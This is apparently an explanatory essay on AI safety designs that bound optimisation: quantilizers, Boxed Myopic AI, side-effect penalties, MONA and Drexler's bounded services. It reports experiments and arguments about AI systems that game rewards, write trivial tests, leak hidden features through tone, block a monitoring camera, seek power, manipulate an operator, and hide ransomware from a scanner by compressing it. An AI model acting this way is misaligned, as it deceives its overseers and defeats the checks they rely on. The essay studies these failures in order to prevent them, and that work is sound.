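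The quantilizers did better than reinforcement learning in all three tasks, because the reinforcement learners gamed the score. For example, the robot trained to lean forward leaned over and fell. But the quantilizers clearly beat imitation only with the robot, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other tasks. Carey's abstract therefore somewhat overstates the results when it says that quantilization outperformed the baselines. Pinball was the only task for which the theory offered a guarantee. The weak results against imitation may be partly because a network trained on a few hundred games only approximates a quantilizer. Still, a company that could get the same results by training a system to imitate its best staff would have little reason to use a quantilizer.

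### Turner's results on power-seeking

The alignment researcher Alex Turner raised a different doubt, that avoiding the maximum may do little to prevent a system from seeking power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses the game Pac-Man to explain it. Pac-Man can go left into a ghost and die, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six different orders. Death has the highest value in two of the orders, and one of the fruits has it in the other four. A maximiser therefore stays alive under two-thirds of the orders, because more outcomes lie on the side where it survives. Turner and Tadepalli count keeping options open in this way as seeking power.

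Their theorem shows that the result holds for any retargetable decision rule, not only for maximising. A rule is retargetable if, whenever it favours death, swapping death's value with a fruit's makes it favour the fruit. Every rule that depends only on the expected values of outcomes is retargetable, including satisficers and quantilizers whose base distribution treats all outcomes as equally likely. For instance, a quantilizer that picks at random between the two most valuable outcomes chooses death at most half the time, and never chooses it in the two of six possible orders where death is the least valuable.

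In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, far more screens lie outside the first room than inside it, so a program that picks a final screen by its value and then finds its way there will usually have to leave the room. The learning program DQN explored too poorly to get out, so the result does not apply to it. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable and therefore produce agents that tend to seek power in the real world.

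The theorem concerns systems that choose an outcome and can competently bring it about. Turner and Tadepalli compare choosing random actions to turning a steering wheel at random, and choosing a random outcome to driving to a randomly chosen destination. In a game, a program that presses random buttons soon dies, but one that picks a random ending has to survive long enough to reach it. So if most endings require power, a system that samples from a uniform base distribution over endings will usually seek power, even without quantilizing.

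Turner's result is a strong objection to relying on mild search alone, but a much weaker one to Taylor's original proposal, which uses a base distribution of ordinary human plans. Swapping the values of outcomes does not make bizarre plans any more common in that distribution, and Taylor's bound applies to grabbing power as it does to any other harm. If one ordinary plan in a million involves an attempt to take over other companies' computers, a 1% quantilizer will choose such a plan at most once in ten thousand uses on average, however well the plan scores.

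Thorstad argues that theorems like this one do not establish that agents would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity. In the Pac-Man example, having power only means not having met the ghost, which harms nobody. The counting also gives every arrangement of values the same weight, but engineers do not choose what to reward at random. Turner and Tadepalli say that they have not proved that anyone will build such agents.

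### Best-of-n sampling and KL penalties in language models

Language models make the base distribution easier to obtain, since a trained model already gives a probability to every possible answer. Developers can have the model write n answers to a prompt, score them with a reward model, and keep the best. This method, called best-of-n sampling, satisfies nearly the same theorem as a quantilizer. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. The expected harm is therefore at most n times the base model's. If a disastrous answer has a base probability of one in 10,000 and gets the top score, best-of-100 sampling chooses it just under 1% of the time, almost exactly as often as the 1% quantilizer does.

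Generating a hundred answers and using only one takes a lot of compute. *BOND* (2024) describes how to train a model to produce the kind of answer that best-of-n sampling would have selected, but in one attempt. The method estimates how good an answer is by sampling other answers to the same prompt and counting how many score no higher. The trained model only approximates best-of-n sampling, so the bound for best-of-n no longer strictly applies.

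Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to score well with a reward model built from people's judgements, usually relies on a penalty instead. The training maximises the reward minus a multiple of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new model P has moved from the base model D:

KL = Σ P(a) log(P(a)/D(a)).

A quantilizer limits the ratio P(a)/D(a) for every answer. KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio over the answers the new model gives, so a rare answer adds little even if its own ratio is enormous. If training raises the probability of a disastrous answer from one in a billion to one in a hundred, and only scales the other answers down slightly to compensate, the KL divergence is only about 0.15. For a 1% quantilizer it can reach 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100. The quantilizer can therefore have a much larger KL divergence from its base,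 yet it makes the disaster at most a hundred times more likely, while the training in this example makes it ten million times more likely.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this gap can be serious when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, which means that extreme errors become rare only slowly as they get larger. A model can then give answers with a reward above some huge number t with probability c/t, and behave like the base model otherwise. These rare answers add about c to the average reward whatever t is, while the KL divergence from the base model shrinks towards zero as t grows. The average reward can thus rise without limit while the answers are on average no better than the base model's. If the errors are instead light-tailed and unrelated to quality, relaxing the KL penalty can improve true quality without limit.

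Kwa and colleagues' result also applies to quantilizers, because sampling from all base answers that score above a cutoff is quantilizing. They show that when scoring errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed and unrelated to quality, the true quality of those answers falls back to the base model's average as the cutoff rises. Taylor's bound still limits the harm, but at a very small q the company would take on extra risk for no improvement.

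Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, to find out which kind of error real reward models have. They used both models to score 30,000 random strings of text, and the larger one to score 16,000 passages written by a chat model. They then searched for text that the larger model would overrate. The results were mostly consistent with light tails. The best text the search found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and increased the reward by less than 0.03. The catastrophic case therefore did not appear, but two fairly small reward models are weak evidence about the systems of 2026, and rewards from other sources, such as the results of long tasks, may behave differently.

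More recent experiments on over-optimisation give some guidance on when to stop optimising. Under Aouad and colleagues' formula, a reward model trained on 300,000 comparisons gives no further gain once the system has moved from its starting behaviour by about the logarithm of 300,000. Best-of-n sampling moves a model by at most the logarithm of n, so, ignoring constants, there is no point in choosing among more than 300,000 samples. This limit is loose, because at n = 300,000 Taylor's kind of bound permits 300,000 times the base model's expected harm. Heavy-tailed errors would produce the flat true reward of the legal-reasoning model in *Better Call Reward*, but so could a proxy that simply favours surface features.

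### A limit that anyone can loosen

A quantilizer's safety depends on a single number, q, which whoever runs the software can change. In the earlier example with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, a courier that lowers q from 10% to 1% raises its average score from 95 to 99.5. If customers choose the courier with the best results, that difference may decide who gets the contract. The chance that a plan uses the depot-gate trick rises from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. But at one plan a day, the courier still has about an even chance of avoiding the trick for the first ten weeks, and it benefits from the higher scores from the first day. It has even less reason to keep q higher if the harm would fall mostly on other people.

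The computing needed for best-of-n sampling limits how hard a system can optimise, because ten times as many samples need roughly ten times as much computing. The training method in *BOND* removes most of that limit, since the finished model answers in one attempt whatever value of N its developers chose. A rival or an inspector would also find it hard to check the setting from outside. Every plan in the top 1% is also in the top 10%, so nobody can tell from a single plan that a company has lowered q.

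## Boxed Myopic AI, confined to one room and one task

A quantilizer is safer because it searches less intensively. Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI) searches at full strength, but its design restricts what it can reach and what it can gain. Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter presented the design in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) and extended it in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021). It is the most precise attempt so far to confine a general system to a local context.

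BoMAI is a variant of AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Cohen and colleagues say AIXI itself would be dangerous. If people reward it by pressing a key on a computer, it will eventually work out that its reward depends on the key. If it then finds a way to take over the world and secure the maximum reward permanently, it will abandon the task and do that.

### The sealed room

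BoMAI runs on a computer in a room with one door, and a human operator sits in the room with it. The system can only print a short text on a screen. The operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The computer has no connection to the outside, and no information can leave the room while the door is closed.

The operator can press a button to open the door, but this ends the episode, and every remaining exchange gets a reward of 0. Suppose the parcel company allows 100 exchanges per episode and its operator asks for a depot plan. If the system talks her into leaving after 40 exchanges, it loses whatever reward it could have received in the other 60. A time limit ends the episode if she never presses the button. The door locks again when an operator starts the next episode.

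In an episode of m exchanges, the system chooses what to print at exchange j so as to maximise the expected value of

r<sub>j</sub> + r<sub>j+1</sub> + … + r<sub>m</sub>,

where each r is the reward for one exchange. Rewards in later episodes count for nothing. Cohen and colleagues argue in four steps that power outside the room is then useless to the system:

1. It chooses its actions only to increase the reward in the current episode.
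2. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode.
3. By then, it has already received all the rewards for that episode.
4. So no change in the outside world can help it get more of the reward it is maximising.

BoMAI could design the parcel company's depots but would gain nothing from owning them. Cohen and colleagues present this as an exception to the argument about instrumental goals, though only for power outside the room. The system would still benefit from influencing the operator, because she types in the rewards.

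As with any local context, both limits are necessary. A system that also counted next month's rewards could gain by having the operator act for it outside the room, and one with an internet connection could try to take control of today's reward before the day ended.

Cohen and colleagues include a human operator to score tasks that no program can score, such as proposing a good research plan, and not as a safeguard. They would let software give the rewards for simpler tasks.

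### What the theorems guarantee

BoMAI has to learn how its world works. It considers a huge set of world-models, which are programs that predict the operator's replies and rewards from what the system prints. At the start of an episode, it picks the model that is most probable given its experience so far and plans how to earn the most reward in that episode if the model is true. In some episodes, a human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses what to print. The more the system expects to learn from the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over the episode.

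Cohen and colleagues first show that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would, apart from a gap that shrinks to zero. BoMAI starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the chance that it consults the mentor falls towards zero. They expect the system to far outperform people, because people don't learn everything their observations could teach them, but they call this speculation.

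The other result is that BoMAI becomes unambitious in the limit. From some episode onwards, it plans only with world-models in which its actions cannot affect the current rewards through the outside world. Designers can make the probability of this as close to 1 as they like.

The four-step argument alone does not establish this, because it describes the real room, while the system acts on its beliefs about the room. The operator's reward is stored as a number in the computer's memory, and somebody could change it later. One world-model might identify the reward with what the operator types, and another with what the memory eventually contains. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, both models fit all past experience equally well. But a system that believed the second model could gain by tricking the operator into starting a process outside the room that would later alter the memory.

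Since evidence cannot separate the two models, Cohen and colleagues use the prior, the probability the system gives each model before it has any experience. Each model is a program with limited working memory during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. The prior multiplies a model's probability by a number β, between 0 and 1, for each extra cell of memory it uses during the episode. A model that tracks outside events during the episode needs cells for them. One that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens can work out those events afterwards, when using more memory does not lower its probability. If β is one half and tracking outside events takes 20 extra cells, the first model starts out about a million times less probable than the second, other things being equal.

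The proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate model in which the system's actions affect its current rewards through the outside world must use more memory during the episode than the true model does. This is plausible, since tracking the room and the outside world should take more memory than tracking the room alone, but nobody has proved it. As a preliminary test, Cohen and colleagues looked at programs that had done well on ten simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole. They used the width of the widest layer in each program's neural network as a stand-in for memory. The tasks had between 2 and 24 variables, the widest layers had between 8 and 1,600 units, and tasks with more variables generally went with wider networks. This is thin evidence, because the programmers had little reason to use the smallest network that would work. Cohen and colleagues claim only that it shows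 how someone could test the assumption.

A designer who uses a harsher memory penalty to be more certain of safety may also have to accept slower learning. The penalty lowers the starting probability of the true model, which still has to track everything relevant in the room. As that probability falls, the proven upper limit on how often the system consults its mentor rises.

The safety theorem also leaves open when the system becomes unambitious. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the system will soon learn that rewards stop when the door opens, which the mentor can demonstrate directly. It will learn this long before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never sees, to make elaborate plans there. That order is plausible for a system that starts with no knowledge. A language model, however, is trained on a large part of the internet before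 anyone gives it a task, so it would enter the room already knowing a great deal about the outside world.

### How far the design would work in practice

Nobody can run BoMAI, because it has to consider practically every world that a computer could simulate to make sure that the true world is among its hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues call it "wildly intractable" and compare it to minimax, an exact method that plays a game by examining every line of play. Minimax would take far too much computation for chess or Go, but programs such as AlphaZero built on the idea. A practical version of BoMAI could keep the room and the short horizon, but it would need a trained network in place of the ideal reasoner, and the theorems would not cover it. A later method, MONA, trains language models on short horizons.

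The room is easier to build. Cohen and colleagues describe a glass chamber inside two layers of concrete, with a near-vacuum around the glass, another between the concrete layers, and a metal cage to block radio signals. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If air leaks into either vacuum, the machinery erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation, killing the operator, though they consider the job much safer than a coal miner's. They also consider whether the operator could signal to the outside by blocking neutrinos, and conclude that a person stops only one every few years. They think a large company could afford all this. Ordinary confinement is much weaker. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access, as IANS reported in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

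However well the room is built, the operator will remember the system's answers when she leaves. An unambitious BoMAI gains nothing from what she does with them. But it prints whatever will earn the most reward from her while she is inside, so it has an incentive to be right only where she can recognise a wrong answer. If she rates depot plans by their forecast of parcels logged on time, the depot-gate trick gets the top rating, and she takes it back to the company. The design removes the incentive to seize power but leaves the bad proxy in place. It also gives up the main protection in Karnofsky's tool, because BoMAI searches for the text that will produce the best reaction, while the tool's search was supposed to ignore how readers would react.

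Cohen and colleagues reply that such deception is not dangerous, so people can correct it by trial and error. If a plan turns out to be faulty, the operators ask for the best argument against the next one, and they become better judges with practice. In one variant, two systems argue opposite sides in front of the operator, and both lose if the door opens early. This reply is good when mistakes do little lasting harm, as with a bad depot plan, which costs money but can be undone by closing the depot. The reply is weaker for advice whose faults appear only after irreversible harm, such as a design for a microbe that someone then releases.

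The system could also threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it the maximum reward. Cohen and colleagues point out that it can act outside only through her, so she can defeat the threat by doing nothing when she leaves. This works if she notices the threat, but she must then also discard the episode's useful advice.

The short horizon limits which tasks the system can do. The operator has to give the rewards before anyone can try the plan, so the system earns nothing extra for a protein that later works in the laboratory. She can type in the results during the next episode, and BoMAI will learn from them because it remembers earlier episodes. A long project could therefore proceed as a series of consultations, but the system would have no reason to prepare for a later episode unless the operator rewarded it for doing so at the time.

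A courier company that relied on BoMAI would also get advice only as fast as someone in a sealed room could read and type. With a practical version of the system, the company could remove both limits by connecting the computer to its network and rewarding the software for annual profit.

### Penalties for side effects

A less drastic approach lets a system act in the world but gives it a reason to leave most of the world alone. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom called this "domesticity", which means giving a system goals that limit its ambitions and activities. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) proposes scoring a system on its task and subtracting a penalty for its overall impact. Because the task score is capped and the penalty is not, success at the task can never make up for an enormous impact.

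Impact is difficult to measure. The wiki entry *low impact* points out that even a twitch of the thumb has a tiny gravitational effect on atoms across the galaxy. If the penalty counts everything an action affects, every action gets the maximum penalty and the system has no reason to prefer a low-impact one. Armstrong and Levinstein instead propose comparing the expected state of the world with what it would be if nobody had switched the system on. The comparison would cover millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices in Shanghai. They hope that no system could take over the world without disturbing some of them.

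Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, use a measure called attainable utility preservation, which looks at how an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. For an action a in situation s, the agent receives

R(s, a) − (λ/N) Σ |Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) − Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅)|.

R is the reward for the task, N is the number of other goals, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect on goal i if it took action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing.

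Suppose a warehouse robot's one other goal is stacking pallets, and it could earn 10 points on that goal if it did nothing now. A shortcut that crushes a forklift would reduce this to 2, so with λ at 1 the penalty is 8. If the shortcut is worth 6 points on the robot's real task, its total score is −2 and the robot avoids it. Taking over a second forklift might let the robot earn 15 points on stacking pallets instead of 10, for a penalty of 5. The formula therefore discourages the robot from gaining power as well as from breaking things.

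The other goals can be ones that nobody cares about. Turner and colleagues used a single randomly generated goal in SafeLife, a game in which an agent moves around a grid of living cells and can easily destroy patterns unrelated to its task. In a pattern-building task, the agent with the standard penalty earned 98% as much reward as an agent trained without one and caused just over half as many side effects. In a cell-removal task, the penalty prevented only about a quarter of the side effects. At five times the standard strength, the agent became more cautious, and at higher settings it stopped moving.

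Armstrong and Levinstein also worry about how strong to make the penalty. Designers could start with one so strong that the system does nothing, then gradually weaken it until the system does something useful. But the next reduction might take the system straight from idleness to dangerous behaviour, and there may be no setting in between that is both safe and useful.

The main objection to all such penalties is that useful work also has an impact. A low-impact system would not aim a laser to deflect an asteroid from the Earth, because saving everyone changes a great deal. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest splitting the job between two systems. One computes the horizontal aim and the other the vertical, each assuming that the other is switched off. Each therefore predicts that the laser will miss, so it can give the right number without predicting any impact. This fails if either can observe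 that the other is running. A simpler solution is to exempt the system's answers from the penalty, but the answers can then be as dangerous as any others, a problem BoMAI shares.

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, explain that an agent could get around a penalty that measures its own abilities by building another system to do the work, or persuading a person to do it, while its own abilities stay the same. They also show that if the penalty compares the world with one in which the agent never acted, an agent that has already done something useful can reduce its penalty by undoing it. Comparing each action with doing nothing from then on, as Turner and colleagues do, avoids that incentive, and *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) supports this choice in its comparison of penalties. But doing nothing can also cause harm, as when a self-driving car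 does nothing on a bend and crashes.

Researchers have begun to adapt these penalties to language models. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) have weaker models score each proposed action against a cautious alternative, and automatically strengthen the penalty after each observed failure. This makes the penalty's strength easier to set, but developers can still reduce it. Turner and colleagues warn that developers may compromise on safety to gain a competitive advantage where the penalty reduces performance.

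## MONA, which trains language models on short horizons

MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is a more practical way to make a system short-sighted than Boxed Myopic AI. Google DeepMind introduced it in January 2025 and tested it on language models. MONA changes only how training assigns credit to each step, so it doesn't need Boxed Myopic AI's sealed room or an ideal reasoner.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) want to prevent what they call multi-step reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward through two or more steps, none of which would be enough alone. They think an overseer can judge a single step much more easily than a long strategy. Their example is the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players until the game was over. Go has a perfect score, so a baffling strategy that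 wins is a good one. But when the score is an imperfect proxy, a baffling strategy that scores well may be brilliant or may be exploiting an error, and the overseer may be unable to tell which. MONA removes the system's reason to learn such strategies, but does not help the overseer judge them.

### The two objectives

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system at step i of a job with T steps learns to choose the action that maximises the expected value of

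r<sub>i</sub> + r<sub>i+1</sub> + … + r<sub>T</sub>,

where each r is the reward for one step. Designers often give later rewards slightly less weight. Under MONA, the system learns to maximise only

r<sup>I</sup><sub>i</sub> + r<sup>A</sup><sub>i</sub>.

The first term is the immediate reward for the step. The second is the approval, an overseer's forecast of how much the step will help with the rest of the job. A system trained this way can still take steps that help much later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they would.

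Suppose the parcel company trains a model on a two-day job. On Monday the model writes the rule for counting a parcel as delivered on time, and a manager scores the rule. On Tuesday it plans the deliveries, and software scores the plan by Monday's rule.

| Monday's rule | Manager's score on Monday | Software's score on Tuesday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count parcels when customers receive them | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
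| Count parcels at the depot gate | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the depot-gate rule because it has the higher total score. MONA trains Monday's step on Monday's score alone, so it favours the honest rule. This works even if the manager does not foresee the trick, as long as she prefers the honest rule on Monday.

A system trained on approval can also outperform people. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the future reward a human expert would earn after each possible step, MONA's system earns at least as much as the expert. It can do better than the expert because it chooses the best single step each time, whereas a perfect imitator would only match her.

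### The incentive theorem

Farquhar and colleagues analyse the two objectives with a diagram in which arrows run from each quantity to whatever it affects. A system has an incentive to control a quantity if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that quantity, to a reward it is meant to maximise. In ordinary reinforcement learning, these paths run through every later situation and every later reward. Under MONA, they run only through the immediate result of the action and the two rewards for that step. The company's model therefore has no incentive on Monday to prepare for a high score on Tuesday.

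It does have an incentive to mislead the manager on Monday, because her approval is part of what it maximises. The theorem concerns the training objective, but a trained model may have aims it acquired in some other way.

The proof fails if later events can affect the approval. If the manager grades Monday's rule on Wednesday, after seeing Tuesday's figures, the depot-gate rule gets the better grade. Training then rewards the model for choosing that rule, as ordinary reinforcement learning would.

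Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on results. In the safest, the overseer imagines finishing the job herself and approves a step if it would help her. This is restrictive, because she has to be able to do the whole job. They expect it will often be better for her to forecast how useful the step will be if the system carries on, without seeing what it does next. She could also consult a prediction market, but traders might spot a hack and predict that it will score well without revealing that it is a hack. At the other extreme, she lets the system finish the job and uses the final reward as her approval, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

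### The test-writing experiment

The main experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and short programming problems, with 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. For each problem, the model first wrote ten tests, each consisting of an input and the expected output, and then wrote a program that was supposed to pass them.

Another copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did not change during training, graded the tests. A test earned 1 point if its input was valid and its expected output correct, 0.3 points if only one of these held, and 0 otherwise. The reward for the first step, writing the tests, was essentially their average score. The reward for the program was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 points per character of code. This reward had ten times the weight of the test-writing reward. Neither reward depended on how much of the problem the tests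 covered, so ten copies of one correct test could get full marks.

Gemini already solved such problems too well for training to improve it much. Farquhar and colleagues therefore told it that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution, which left both methods room to improve it. They report that without this instruction, ordinary reinforcement learning still taught the model to hack, while MONA taught it neither hacking nor anything else new.

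The researchers trained the model ten times with each method, using different random seeds and the same rewards. After 300 to 400 training steps, both versions were writing better programs, but the ordinary version already tended to write narrower tests. One problem asked for a program that capitalises the first and last letters of every word in a text. The ordinary version's test inputs were all single words or empty, while the MONA version also tested whole sentences.

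By about 500 steps, the ordinary version was typically writing one trivial test ten times. When a problem asked it to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA version's program sorted the list. Leaving out the sorting command saved the ordinary version eight characters, worth 0.016 points. Later in training, it wrote even simpler programs that returned the same fixed answer whatever the input.

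Ordinary reinforcement learning ended with the higher measured reward, but MONA did better on the held-out tests, a set of ten to twenty good tests per problem that neither version saw in training. Both methods used the same rewards, so the difference must come from whether the program's reward could influence how the model wrote its tests.

MONA's broader tests are probably due in large part to Gemini's earlier training, because the reward for writing tests did not favour breadth. The experiment is therefore good evidence that MONA removes a reason to cheat, but not that it teaches a model to write thorough tests. MONA also left open a simpler cheat that takes only one step, in which the program looks up each test input and returns the expected answer.

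### The loan and camera experiments

In another experiment, Gemini summarised invented loan applications, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected each one based on its summary. The correct answers in the data always matched nationality. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries and scored higher than is possible without that information. Under MONA, it scored about as high as is possible without using nationality.

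The loan task also showed that the hacking can come back, even with short-sighted training, when approval depends on results. Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the decision from each summary, and used the outcome as approval for the summary. The model learned to write in a tone that led the copy to take nationality into account.

The remaining experiment was a grid game in which the system was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the system blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both boxes into the hole. With MONA, it pushed in one box and stopped. Training with MONA also corrected a system that blocked the camera every time when training began.

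Farquhar and colleagues also varied how many future steps the system's training took into account in this game. Longer horizons tended to improve performance but also made camera-blocking more common. When the approval was inaccurate, the system needed a longer horizon to do the task well, though even with very inaccurate approval some horizons gave good results without hacking. A company that used MONA could therefore make its system more capable by lengthening the horizon, but it would risk bringing the hacks back.

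All three settings were designed to produce multi-step hacks. In a fourth setting, two models bid against each other in a series of auctions, and Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The models explored ways to collude but never settled on one, so there was no stable collusion for MONA to prevent.

### Learned approval

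*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) uses the camera game's public source code to study what happens when approval is less than ideal. In Google DeepMind's released data, the system with ordinary training hacked 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. Heath confirmed these numbers from the data but did not repeat the full training runs.

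The 99.9% figure depends on near-perfect approval, which the researchers calculated from a policy that already played the game correctly. A real overseer has no such policy. Heath replaced the calculated approval with simple statistical models trained on examples to distinguish intended behaviour from hacking. In the best run, the system never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

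This is weak evidence about learned approval. Heath trained that system for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. As Heath points out, a system that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack. Longer training might have made it competent or brought the camera-blocking back. MONA's usefulness depends on whether an affordable overseer can give good enough approval for a difficult task, which is still unknown.

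### What MONA gives up

MONA does not prevent single-step hacks, such as a chatbot agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion because people rate agreement highly. Designers have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge. Farquhar and colleagues suggest keeping steps safely below the size at which a single step could do unacceptable harm. This becomes harder as systems become more capable, because a very capable system might do a lot of damage in one short message.

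MONA also doesn't rule out multi-step hacks. A step that looks useful to the overseer may happen to set up a hack that the system can then exploit with little foresight. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than a system that searches for such hacks.

The main drawback is that a system trained with MONA will not learn good strategies that its overseer cannot understand. It would probably never have learned AlphaGo's 37th move. A parcel company might miss a strange but excellent depot network, though it would also avoid strange networks that only look excellent on paper. MONA is worth using if a bad strategy could do far more harm than a good one could do good. Farquhar and colleagues think this is not true of today's systems, and they recommend against using MONA on them. For now, they would rather developers monitored their systems more closely and corrected hacks as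 they found them.

MONA's designers expect monitoring to become less reliable as systems improve. In their example, a company trains an agent to make money online, and the agent starts sending ransomware, software that locks people's files until they pay. A scanner catches the malicious code. If the company then trains the agent to avoid triggering the scanner, ordinary reinforcement learning may teach it to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. MONA gives the agent no incentive to learn this, even if the overseer has never thought about compression, because compressing the code does not make a step look more useful to her.

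This argument is convincing for hacks that need preparation the overseer would see no point in. It does not cover preparation that also has an innocent use. For example, if compressing files also saves storage, the overseer may approve of it, and the agent will then learn to do it.

### How varied training can spread a strategy

MONA trains a system on short horizons, but it does not confine the system to one subject. Developers train general models in many environments, from programming to customer service, and a habit a model learns in one may carry over to the others.

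*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models will scheme against their developers, wrote the paper with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

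A much simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 training updates, and each update that rewards a habit makes it 1% more common. Some habits are tricks that each work in only one environment. Another habit, working out what the grader rewards, works in every environment but starts out 10,000 times rarer than any of the tricks. If there is only one environment, all 1,000 updates reward both its trick and the general habit, so the general habit remains 10,000 times rarer. If the updates are split evenly across 100 environments, only 10 reward each trick, making it about 10% more common. All 1,000 still reward the general habit, which becomes about 21,000 times more common and ends up nearly twice as common as any one trick.

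*Physics of RL*, which describes an earlier toy model, reaches a similar conclusion. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before reward-seeking dominates, and the relation is roughly a power law.

If the theory is correct, MONA would affect which general habit spreads, though it would not stop one from spreading. In every environment, MONA rewards the model for winning approval for its current step. A model that aimed only for that approval would have little use for money or computing power next month, and in this sense its aims would remain local even if it worked on every subject.

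But a model might instead learn to value approval in general, including approval it could get later. MONA's training discourages steps that give up approval now for more later, because those steps score worse. It does not discourage preparations that do not reduce approval now. The aim a model learns may depend on training details that its designers did not consider important. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks and tested the resulting agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that the most salient features of the training tasks drove the agents' behaviour in those environments.

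A designer who wants a system with local aims therefore has a reason to limit the variety of its training as well as the horizon. Training a planner only on parcels would suit the parcel company, but a developer of general models would lose much of their breadth by limiting variety in this way.

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether reinforcement learning makes today's models seek reward. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a test on versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, and found that later versions sided more with the grader. In December, vigji tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*,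 2026). The two models were trained differently, so this does not refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning need not produce reward-seeking in every model.

### Training horizons in practice

Developers already did something close to MONA when they trained chatbots on people's ratings of single answers. The rater approves one step at a time, so the chatbot gains nothing in training from setting up a later reply. Rewarding an agent for the final result of a whole task removes that protection. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* lists reinforcement learning on longer tasks among the trends shaping new models, so training seems to be moving away from short horizons.

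It is unclear whether any frontier developer deliberately limits the horizon when training its products. Outsiders would find this hard to check, because developers keep many details of their training secret. Even the MONA paper omits proprietary parts of its reinforcement learning procedure.

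## Eric Drexler's proposal for many bounded services

MONA and Boxed Myopic AI each limit a single system, whereas Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposes dividing the work among many limited systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he calls this Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, such as translating a document or designing a spacecraft. Each task is bounded, with limits on time and resources. Together, the services could do anything a general agent could, at a superhuman level. They include developing new services, so the collection can grow to meet new demands.

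In his EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler explained that the C in CAIS (Comprehensive AI Services) "does the work of the G in AGI", or artificial general intelligence. He avoided the term AGI because people take it to mean an agent. In his view, agents are among the products that services can build. In *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*, a summary of Drexler's 210-page report, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah says the core idea is to look at the path by which people will develop general intelligence.

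### Designing and building a bridge

Drexler describes how AI services could design a complex product. His later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* extends this to how people would choose among plans and have them carried out. If a city wanted a bridge, the work might go as follows.

| Stage | Who does the work | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Specify | A service questions the council and drafts a specification | The council has to approve the draft |
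| Design | Three competing services generate, simulate and score designs | Each has one week and a fixed amount of computing |
| Criticise | Other services look for faults in the designs | They can report faults but cannot change a design |
| Choose | The council and its engineers compare the designs | No service can make this decision |
| Build | Separate services order steel, schedule cranes and inspect welds | Each has its own budget, deadline and authority |
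| Review | A monitoring service reports problems | The engineers decide whether to revise the plan |

The goal is in the specification, and the plans are documents that the council can discard. No service is responsible for getting the bridge built. A design service completes its task when it delivers a design, whether or not the council chooses that design or builds the bridge.

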